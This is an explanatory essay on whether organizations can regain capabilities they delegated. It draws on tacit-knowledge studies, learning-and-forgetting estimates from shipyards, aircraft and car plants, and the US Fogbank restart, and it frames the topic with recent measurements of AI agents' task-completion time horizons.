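# Can Organizations Regain Abilities They Have Handed Over? Evidence from Industry and Its Bearing on AI

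## What is lost when an organization hands work over

Organizations often stop doing work that they once did themselves. A carmaker starts buying its seats, a bank passes its computer systems to a contractor, a country closes its shipyards and orders ships abroad, or an accounts office leaves invoice matching to software. Delegation means handing such work to a supplier, a contractor, another country's industry or a machine. The organization that did the work had a capability, a proven ability to do that kind of work to a required standard, cost and speed. Delegation moves the work at once, but the capability may fade quickly, slowly or hardly at all. The organization often finds out how much of it remains only when it wants the work back, because a supplier has failed or raised its prices, or because the work matters more than anyone expected. Reacquisition means getting a capability back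 to a stated standard after delegating it or letting it lapse. Governments and companies have tried it with ships, computer chips, drug ingredients and weapons materials, with mixed results.

Artificial intelligence has made the subject current, because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the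 best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote METR's November update, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

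Companies are deciding which work their people will stop doing. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 firms that use the company's Claude models. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it. These firms are Anthropic's own customers and may not represent firms in general. The pattern still matters for reacquisition, because a firm that keeps its experienced staff but stops recruiting retains its capability for now and has nobody in training to replace them.

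### Where a capability sits

In a restaurant that bakes its own bread, the baker has the individual skill of judging by touch when the dough is ready. The kitchen has routines: somebody lights the oven at five, the pastry cook keeps the long bench clear until seven, and a waiter warns the baker when a large party has booked. Its documents are recipe cards, and its equipment includes an oven with a hot corner that everyone knows to avoid. Its suppliers are a mill that delivers the same flour each week and a mechanic who understands that make of oven.

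Suppose a restaurant owner stops baking bread in-house and starts buying it from a wholesale bakery. In the first month the restaurant loses nothing and could bake again the next day. Three years later, the baker works in another town, the owner has sold the oven to make room for a second fridge, the mill no longer takes such small orders, and the pastry cook uses the long bench all morning. The recipe cards are still in the drawer, but they don't show that the restaurant can still bake, because recipes last longest and are the least useful part on their own. The other parts fade at different speeds. Economists use production records to estimate one of these speeds as a retention rate, the share of an organization's stock of experience that remains after one month without new production.

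### Know-how that nobody has written down

Written instructions fall short because much know-how is tacit. People have it but have not written it down, and perhaps cannot, so it passes mainly through shared practice. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction), traces the idea to Polanyi's politics. Polanyi feared that states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, were destroying the freedom of science, and he opposed calls for state planning of research in Britain. He reasoned that if the knowledge of how to do research was personal, no government could possess it, and only working scientists could manage science. The idea has lasted longer than that dispute.

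The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define tacit knowledge more strictly, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" and so is hard to pass on by impersonal means such as documents and computer files (quoted in Carrigan 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). The distinction in parentheses matters in practice. If know-how is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble, an organization can write it down before it delegates the work. If it is hard or impossible to write down, the organization keeps it only as long as it keeps the people who have it.

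The best-known evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defense laboratory announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

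Nobody Collins interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved people who moved for longer stays. Even after a visit, first attempts often failed, and the builders went back with more questions. Two respondents had tried, without success, to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser.

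The missing knowledge could be mundane. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance (its opposition to a changing current) kept the laser from working. Builders who had seen a working laser made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The source laboratories did not always know what mattered either. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

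Secrecy accounted for part of the difficulty. Rival laboratories answered questions without volunteering anything, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth but not the whole truth. Collins conceded that a new experimental device was probably an unusually good illustration of his argument, and that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. The difficulty extends beyond lasers. As Collins reported in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, and a lack of tacit knowledge explains at least some of the delay.

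Tacit know-how can later be built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Early on, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine. An organization that gave up such work before the machines arrived could take it back more easily than it first learned it, if others had kept working in the field.

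### Knowing enough to use outside help

An organization that has lost a capability can look for help outside, but it needs some knowledge of its own to use that help. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their evidence included psychological research in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal went on to learn LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Firms build absorptive capacity partly as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. A firm that delegates this work may therefore stop gaining the knowledge it needs to judge the people who now do it.

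Hiring experts is only a partial remedy. Much of the relevant knowledge is about the firm itself, such as how its procedures run, what its particular problems are and who can help with them. People learn this only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found new technical staff took considerable time to become fully part of the organization. One well-informed person is also not enough, because the firm cannot act on what that person brings in from outside if colleagues lack the background to follow it.

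Cohen and Levinthal described an extreme outcome in fast-moving fields, "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a field no longer understands the signals that would show the field becoming valuable. If it notices later, catching up costs more than it would have earlier because the firm has less knowledge to build on, so staying out may be the rational choice. They reached this conclusion by reasoning. Their statistical tests examined how much firms spend on research and did not follow firms that left a field and tried to return, so lockout is a prediction to be tested against actual attempts to regain lost abilities.

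### Suppliers and skills that a region shares

Part of a capability lies outside the organization. *Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009) calls this part the industrial commons, meaning the research know-how, engineering skills and manufacturing competence that companies in an industry share, usually within one region. Pisano and Shih thought that managers who defended outsourcing as reversible overlooked the damage to everyone else. In their account, when one large company saves money by outsourcing an activity, competition pushes its rivals to do the same. Jobs become scarce, experienced people move away and students choose other fields. Suppliers of materials, tools and components lose their customers and leave as well. A single company cannot easily restore the commons on its own.

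Their main example is the personal computer. In the late 1980s American makers began outsourcing circuit board assembly to contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China, and saw little risk because they kept the designs. The contractors had thin margins and wanted better-paid work, so they moved on to assembling the whole machine, then managing the supply chain, then detailed engineering. Eventually they designed and made virtually all Windows notebooks. Apple, the exception, also outsourced its manufacturing but kept a first-rate design capability by staying deeply involved in component selection, industrial design and software.

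In Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih* (2012), Shih described taking over Kodak's consumer digital business in 1997 and finding engineers in Rochester, New York, working on a highly automated line for digital cameras. The United States no longer had the expertise to make the cameras' displays, image sensors, zoom lenses or the tiny motors that drive the lenses. Kodak had given up all but its simplest cameras because its profits came from film, and American television makers had moved their assembly to Asia. Shih concluded that such losses are often "very expensive or impossible to reverse."

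That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Shih also put Kodak's labor costs in Rochester at more than 100 times China's, so missing suppliers were not the only obstacle. Pisano and Shih chose cases to support a call for new policy, and did not count how many companies had tried to bring work back or how they fared.

### Three ways back

An organization that wants a lost capability back can buy it from a surviving holder, retrain people who once had it, or reinvent it.

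A surviving holder is a person or organization that still has the capability and could teach it or sell it back. The laser builders turned to such holders when they visited working laboratories. Dennis recounts that when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in the 1930s, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. The holder must also be willing to help. In Collins's account, the British laboratory that helped the others most freely was far enough ahead to have little to fear from them, and even it became harder to approach as the inquiries piled up. The buyer also needs enough absorptive capacity to learn from what it buys.

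Retraining means calling back people who used to do the work, or refreshing the skills of those who moved to other tasks. Unlike outside experts, these people already know the organization. But retraining is no longer possible once they have retired or lost the skill through lack of use (deskilling). Nor is it an option for newcomers who never learned the skill because a machine did the practice tasks (never-skilling).

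When nobody can or will teach a skill, people can still reinvent it. The Soviet Union had plans of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, to build a nuclear industry and work out practices that the Americans already had. Dennis also describes the second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore, which had access to all the written knowledge of the first. Its first two tests failed, partly because its designers insisted on novel designs. He judges that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a determined program, but will make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. Unlike the first inventors, people who reinvent something have the advantage of knowing that it can be done.

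### Three measures of success

Whether a reacquisition succeeded depends on how success is measured. The most basic measure is whether the technology works. This was easy to see with the TEA laser, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. But one scientist Collins interviewed said that laboratories' big lasers ran perhaps one day in five, so the measure also has to specify how reliably the technology must work.

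A harder test is whether the organization can do the work to that standard at a competitive cost. The restaurant could hire a new baker, buy an oven and make excellent bread again, but if each loaf cost three times the wholesale price, bringing the baking back would have failed as a business decision.

The remaining measure is whether the work still depends on outsiders, and the answer can differ for a company and its country. *Reshoring and Insourcing* (Foerstl, Kirchoff and Bals, 2016) separates the location of work from its ownership. Reshoring brings production back to the country it had left, whoever owns the plant. Backsourcing, which the paper calls insourcing, means that a company takes back work it had given to a contractor. When the toy brand Wham-O moved Frisbee production from a Chinese supplier to an American one, the United States regained the work, but the company still relied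 on a supplier. JP Morgan Chase regained work for itself, but not for the country, when it took back its American computer services from IBM. The headphone maker Sleek Audio both reshored and backsourced its production by moving it from a Chinese supplier to its own American plant.

The measures can also conflict. A defense ministry may pay several times the market price for a part so that no foreign government can cut off the supply, but a company usually cannot pay that much if its rivals still buy the cheaper part.

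## How fast organizations forget: evidence from production records

Shipyards and aircraft factories record the hours of labor that go into each ship or plane. Economists use these records to track one side of a capability, its cost, and to see what happens to it when production slows. Their starting point is the learning curve. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright showed that the labor needed for an airframe fell as the number already built rose. Engineers came to speak of a "20 percent learning curve", on which the hours fall by 20% every time total past output doubles. As an equation, the curve is

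L = A × K^(−b)

where L is the labor, in hours, that the next unit needs, A is the labor that the very first unit took, K is the stock of experience, which starts at 1, and b sets how steeply the hours fall. On a 20 percent curve b is about 0.32, because doubling K multiplies the hours by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8. In this original version K is simply a count of output so far. A plane finished ten years ago counts for as much as one finished last month, and experience can only grow.

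Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The caution was reasonable, since hours also fall when a factory buys better machines or simplifies the product. Thompson's earlier survey, *Learning by Doing* (2010), concluded that where productivity keeps growing, something besides passive learning is generally contributing. Forgetting is also hard to isolate, because anything that raises hours can look like lost experience.

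### A stock of experience that shrinks

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) dropped the assumption that experience lasts forever. They let the stock fade:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of month t, K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and q(t) is the number of units finished during the month. The factor λ is the monthly retention rate. If λ equals 1, the equation becomes the ordinary learning curve. If λ is below 1, the stock shrinks whenever new production does not replace what fades, and the hours per unit rise. Economists call this loss organizational forgetting. They cannot observe K directly, so they choose the values of λ and b that together best fit the recorded hours.

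Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the equation to 13 American yards that built Liberty ships, the standardized cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated λ at 0.75 a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep 0.75^12, or 3.2%, of its stock of knowledge.

The answer depends heavily on λ. The last column of the table below compares the first unit after a year's stop with the last unit before it, assuming a 20 percent learning curve.

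| Retention rate λ, per month | Stock left after a year without production | Time for the stock to halve | Labor hours after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 2.4 months | 3.0 times as many |
| 0.90 | 28% | 6.6 months | 1.5 times as many |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months | 1.2 times as many |

Raising λ from 0.90 to 0.96 more than doubles what is left after a year, because the difference compounds over twelve months. An estimate of λ is therefore of little use for planning unless it is accurate to about two decimal places.

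Under this equation, an organization can also hold only a limited stock of experience. At a steady output of q units a month, the stock levels off at q/(1−λ), where new production just replaces what fades. That is four months' output if λ is 0.75 and 25 months' output if λ is 0.96. If an organization halves its output but keeps producing, its stock will eventually halve too, and on a 20 percent learning curve its hours per unit will rise by 25 percent.

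Forgetting is hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* gives the example of a production record that could be explained equally well by a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. To tell the two apart, economists need an organization whose output rose and fell, and knowledge of what else changed during that time.

### The dispute over the Liberty ships

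Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data on the wartime shipyards from primary sources in the National Archives. He found rates of forgetting much smaller than earlier estimates, and possibly zero. The richer records let him account for changes in what the yards were building, try other forms of the learning curve, and examine how forgetting related to labor turnover.

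Changes in the product are the easiest source of error to see. Suppose a yard that has built the same cargo ship for a year switches to a more complicated vessel. Hours per ship jump because the work is harder or less familiar. An economist with data only on tonnage and hours will conclude that the yard has lost experience, and will underestimate λ. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about factories in general. Workers may wrongly apply to one product what they learned on another, and the resulting setback can be mistaken for forgetting. Epple was one of the three economists behind the original Liberty estimate.

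Labor figures can also overstate forgetting. In a slow month, a yard may keep workers it does not need because it expects to need them again soon. Hours per ship then rise even though nobody has forgotten anything.

Equipment can push the estimate in the same direction. If a yard adds cranes and welding gear as its output grows, later ships take fewer hours. Without figures for equipment, the yard seems to have learned far more from recent production than from older production, which is the pattern a low λ describes.

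Thompson studied the same wartime case with better data, so the 0.75 figure is a poor basis for general claims about how fast organizations forget. His result may not apply to industries with different turnover or kinds of work.

### Lockheed's L-1011

Benkard had unusually good data. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984 and gave him the direct labor hours for individual planes. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year with the state of the airline business. Lockheed used the same plants throughout and subcontracted about the same share of the work, so changes in plant or subcontracting, which often confuse such comparisons, were less likely to distort the results.

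The first 112 planes followed an ordinary learning curve, with hours falling by about 30% for each doubling of output. Plane 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Hours then climbed to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

Benkard tested several explanations for the rise. A strike lasted through the final three months of 1977, but output was already very low and the strike variables explained almost nothing. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was highest. Part of the rise came from the introduction of the L-1011-500, a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other, so the first -500 needed about 25% more labor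 than the standard plane would have. But hours per plane for the -500 kept rising for about two years after its introduction, while output was also rising, which a one-time setback from the new design does not explain.

Adding forgetting to the model explained roughly three-quarters of the variation in hours that the ordinary learning curve had left unexplained. When Benkard treated all versions as the same plane, he estimated a monthly retention rate (λ) of 0.952, which leaves 55% of the stock of experience after a year. When he allowed for differences between versions, he got 0.960, which leaves 61%. The product-mix problem therefore affected this study too, but correcting for it changed the one-year figure by only six percentage points. The standard error on the corrected rate was 0.003, so if the model is right, the one-year figure probably lies between 57% and 66%.

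The likely cause was changes in who did each job. When orders fell, Lockheed laid workers off, and when orders recovered it often could not get the same ones back. The union contract made the disruption worse because it let senior employees claim better jobs as these opened and displace people below them during layoffs. A single opening sometimes affected as many as ten positions, and each person who moved had to learn a new task. Workers may also have forgotten how to do their own tasks, since they could spend four weeks on one assembly before starting the next, but Benkard could not separate the two effects with his data.

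Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski challenged this account in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*. Using firms' internal records, they argued that other studies lacked data on factors that affect costs and could therefore overestimate forgetting. They thought simpler explanations fit at least as well. They found that costs soon returned to normal after strikes that affected production of the L-1011 and the MD-80, a McDonnell Douglas airliner. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* covers this result.

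The strike evidence only partly undermines Benkard's argument. After a strike, mostly the same people return to the same jobs, while many laid-off workers do not return to theirs. If experience leaves with workers, a factory should recover quickly from a strike and slowly from a layoff, and Benkard found that the 1977 strike had little effect. The strike evidence does weaken the idea that experience fades by 4% a month even when the workforce stays intact.

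### Factories that forgot little

Egelman and colleagues studied a factory that made high-technology hardware components for an American company, which moved production there from the United States between 2001 and 2004. They had about ten years of weekly data, along with measures of how many product generations the plant was making at once and how many special versions customers had ordered. They estimated a retention rate of 1.001 a week, indistinguishable from no forgetting.

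Two things limit what can be concluded from that result. Demand grew and the factory kept adding workers, so there were few long slowdowns in which forgetting could have been detected. The estimate is also weekly, so small losses compound. With a standard error of 0.002, the weekly retention rate could be 0.997, which would mean losing about 14% of the stock in a year. That would still be much slower than Benkard's rate.

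Egelman and colleagues list six earlier studies that found significant losses of experience and two, including Thompson's, that found little or none. Published studies may overrepresent organizations that forgot, because economists have less to report when a factory keeps its skills, but the split is also consistent with differences between kinds of work. When Benkard wrote, economists had documented forgetting in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises. All three use a lot of labor, depend on what individual workers learn, and have fairly high turnover.

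Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one model year. The plant was starting almost from scratch, with a redesigned car and a new production process. The study measured defects instead of labor hours, and found that the average per car fell from about 70 to about 20 in eight weeks, then drifted down to around 10.

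Levitt and colleagues estimated that the plant lost between 3% and 7% of its stock of experience a week, equivalent to a monthly λ of roughly 0.72 to 0.86. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that only 3% to 20% of the stock would remain after a 45-week model year without production. But a model with forgetting fit the data only slightly better than an ordinary learning curve, because production had mostly been rising. Defects were highest on Mondays, which is consistent with some forgetting over the weekend, though Levitt and colleagues suspected other causes as well.

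### Experience in the plant and experience in people

The more useful finding from the car plant is that a second shift of new workers had a lower defect rate than the first shift from the outset. The company added the second shift seven weeks after production began, and its workers had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. Over the year, their defect rate averaged 5% to 10% lower. This suggests that the know-how was not in the heads of the first shift, because the newcomers should then have repeated at least some of its early mistakes.

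Stations that caused many defects during one shift also tended to cause many during the other, even though different people worked at them. Days with unusually many absences had only slightly more defects. Levitt and colleagues calculated that reducing absences to the level of the plant's better days would have cut average defects by about 1%. They concluded that most of what the plant had learned was in its physical equipment or its organization, such as adjusted tools, redesigned stations and better procedures. They could not rule out that the first shift taught the second everything in that one week. The learning was not general skill at making cars either, because defects on each new variant of the car started high and had to come down again.

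An owner can keep tools and layouts longer than it can keep people, so a company that mothballs a plant with its adjusted equipment in place may lose less than Benkard's figures suggest. It loses that advantage when it sells the equipment or hands it to the contractor, and companies that delegate the work for good have little reason to keep the equipment.

Evidence from a broader set of companies supports the distinction between equipment and people. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of one carmaker. Each year the suppliers lost more than 16% of their quality gains from ordinary production experience and 13% of their gains from deliberate improvement projects. If the loss were spread evenly over the year, 16% would correspond to a monthly λ of about 0.985, although a quality gain is not the same as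 a stock of experience. Gains from projects that changed the production process faded, while gains from quality assurance projects did not. Knowledge built into technology lasted better than knowledge held in routines or by individual employees.

When work depends on people's skills, an organization can forget because staff leave or because those who stay get out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two causes using records of ambulance companies and their staff. They found that the companies did forget, and that a sizable decay in individual skills was part of the reason. Retaining all the staff would therefore not have been enough to prevent forgetting, because people also need to keep doing the work.

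How much is forgotten also depends on the kind of task. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a 1989 laboratory study, drew on earlier psychology suggesting that people forget little of continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle, and much more of procedural tasks, such as operating a computer. Assembling aircraft involves both, while much office work is closer to the procedural kind.

### From a slowdown to a complete stop

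Production records are good evidence of the losses from a slowdown. They also suggest that organizations retain some of their earlier experience when they relearn. At the car plant, a new variant began with fewer defects than the original model had at launch, and it caught up with the original within four weeks. In Benkard's study, the -500 started with about 70% of the experience from the standard plane.

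The forgetting equation of Argote, Beckman and Epple assumes that the stock of knowledge loses a fixed proportion each month. The stock therefore never quite reaches zero, which implies that a returning producer always has a head start. The records discussed here contain no gap in production long enough to test whether this holds.

The equation also implies that factories that forget quickly relearn quickly, because when λ is low, only the last few months of work count for much. Suppose two factories have worked at a steady pace for years, both stop for twelve months, and both then return at once to their old output. The factory with a λ of 0.75 restarts with 3% of its former stock and reaches 83% after six months. The factory with a λ of 0.96 restarts with 61% but reaches only 70% in the same time. A low retention rate by itself therefore does not show that a capability is hard to regain.

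That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the factory returns at once to its old output. A factory can do so only if it still has enough workers, its equipment, its suppliers and its customers. An organization gives these up when it delegates the work completely, and the equation has no term for any of them. Benkard's figures even leave out the L-1011's wings, tail and doors, which subcontractors made, so a supplier that closed would appear in them only as an unexplained delay.

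Moving work can also do damage that a slowdown does not. Benkard mentions that Lockheed twice relocated production of the P-3, a naval patrol aircraft. The move in the middle of a production run had a "disastrous" effect on the program, while the move between two runs had very little effect. This is an anecdote without figures, but it suggests that the timing of a transfer can matter as much as the time that passes.

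The longest interruptions, such as those modern naval shipyards have faced between submarine programs, can last years and lead to the loss of design teams and suppliers. Estimates of λ from working factories cannot safely be extended to such gaps. Lockheed provides no evidence about restarting after a long gap, because it ended the L-1011 program in the early 1980s, after losing several billion dollars on it, and never tried to restart it.

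## Rebuilding a lost nuclear weapon material

In the 1990s the American nuclear weapons program stopped making a classified material code-named Fogbank and dismantled most of the buildings that had produced it. In 2000 the government decided it needed Fogbank again, but its engineers did not make it successfully until 2008. Two sociologists had warned in 1995 that weapons knowledge would fade once the people who held it stopped passing it on.

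### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that if design work stops and no new generation learns from the present designers, the weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Although the physics would survive in textbooks, the designers' tacit knowledge would die with them, and a country that wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention again.

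Some of their evidence was historical. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper version of the argument, describes how the wartime physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Edward Teller recalled that a colleague advised him not to join Los Alamos, the new design laboratory, because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Besides the Soviet Union's four-year effort to copy the American bomb, they cite a British attempt, which took longer than the American project and produced a significantly different design even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

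These cases are limited evidence because the countries that copied the bomb also had to build a nuclear industry, which the Soviet Union did while recovering from a war. The four years it took therefore include more than the time needed to recover tacit knowledge. The sociologists' interviews are more direct evidence. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that their computer programs, some of them a million lines long, did not replace human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast.

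MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Uninvention in their sense makes rebuilding nuclear weapons slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

One reply came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a Sandia paper on knowledge loss, described weapons work as both more stable and more contested than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined. The United States had ended underground nuclear tests in 1992, and laboratory staff were arguing, often heatedly, about how to stay confident in the weapons without them. Designers had moved from inventing new warheads to looking after old ones, which kept some of their knowledge in use. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the argument beyond designers. It treats permanent disarmament as the "unmaking"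 of a whole weapons complex, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of that process.

The Fogbank case tests a narrower version of the idea, because production stopped for only one material while the laboratories, the budget and most of the surrounding organization stayed in place.

### Restarting production

The fullest account of the restart is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the government began refurbishing the W76, a Navy submarine warhead, to make it last another 20 to 30 years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, needed new Fogbank for the job.

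NNSA knew from the start that remaking the material was one of the program's highest risks. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The only remaining facility was a pilot plant that could make small test quantities. Because the material was secret, the agency could not buy it on the open market.

NNSA sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look into a substitute material that was easier to make. It carried out none of the three as planned.

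The factory was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied. The agency imposed stricter ones late in the project, so the contractor had to add equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The manager of the warhead program had no authority over the construction and could not settle the dispute. Y-12 had evidently lost some of its ability to open a new plant as well as its ability to make Fogbank, but the risk plan dealt mainly with Fogbank.

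NNSA ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads. When funding returned in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. The plant was meant for this kind of discovery, but the staff did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Computer simulations also could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. Still, in its own review of an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, NNSA had warned that having made something in the past did not guarantee that it could be made again. That program had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, in part because the agency was restarting a production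 complex that had deteriorated.

### An ingredient nobody knew about

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and factories, but still missed the September deadline.

Los Alamos explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. As The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts, most of the original staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. The new Fogbank was faulty because it was purer than the old. The original process had left behind an impurity that a later step relied on, and modern purification removed more of it. Nobody in the 1980s had documented the impurity, tested for it or controlled it, because nobody knew that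 it mattered.

The new team's failures resembled some that the original makers had noted, which suggests that the old plant had sometimes gone wrong for the same reason without anyone understanding why. Once the investigators found the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it on purpose in a separate step and began to monitor it.

Tacit knowledge does not explain this case well. The laser builders whom Collins studied lacked know-how that they could learn by visiting other laboratories, but the original makers of Fogbank lacked the crucial knowledge too. A retired Y-12 engineer might have recognized the symptoms sooner but could not have identified the impurity, and apprentices would have learned to make good Fogbank without learning why it was good. The old purification method had worked by accident, so the capability was safe only until someone changed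 that method, which happened when the plant was rebuilt to modern standards.

Much of the knowledge was in the plant itself, as at the car plant whose second shift did well from the start. An owner that demolishes such a plant may lose knowledge that no former employee can describe. Fuller records of the procedure would not necessarily help, because the records would also have to show what was in the materials. Los Alamos now puts much effort into preserving and teaching weapons knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026), but an archive can hold only what somebody thought to write down or keep.

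### What the restart cost

NNSA finished the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, made up of three items:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixing the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the substitute material after all, from 2007 | $23 million |
| Keeping Pantex, the Texas assembly plant, on standby | $24 million |

The largest expense was for a different capability, assembling warheads. Pantex had none to assemble until the parts arrived, and NNSA spent the money partly to keep the plant's technicians in practice.

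Some accounts give a higher total of $92 million, which counts the substitute twice by adding its $23 million to the $69 million that already includes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) notes that a *Washington Post* article gave $23 million as the price of the production facility, while the audit assigns that sum to the substitute.

These figures all understate the full cost of getting Fogbank back. An overrun excludes spending that NNSA had already planned, and the three items exclude the new factory and the earlier work in the pilot plant. The full cost was therefore well above the $22 million spent on the fix. It was still modest relative to the whole program, since $69 million is about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA estimated for the W76 in 2009. A government that can't buy the material elsewhere can easily bear an extra 2%,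 but companies with competitors often can't, and they may not be able to wait eight years either.

Beyond the $69 million, the delay forced the Navy to replace aging parts in its existing warheads while it waited. NNSA also raised its planned yearly output so it could still finish on the original date, which left less room for further mistakes. It delivered the last of the refurbished warheads in 2018.

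### Had NNSA lost the recipe?

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA objected to such accounts from auditors and journalists, and denied that it had forgotten how to make the material in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed its problems on the decision in the early 1990s to dismantle the factory and on the retirements that followed, and said that any complex new production line runs into them.

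The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both say that the experienced staff had gone, and NNSA did have enough documents to reconstruct a process, but that process produced material the agency could not use. The original makers had never had the complete recipe, so even a full set of their records would have left out a necessary ingredient. In that respect, the agency ended up knowing more about Fogbank than it had in the 1980s.

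NNSA also called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product". It said the material had met its design requirements, and nothing in the later history of the W76 suggests otherwise. But the original had been used in nuclear tests, and the new material can't be while the United States refrains from testing, so the claim that it works rests on laboratory tests and computer models. NNSA's confidence may well be justified, though it differs from the kind the Navy had asked for.

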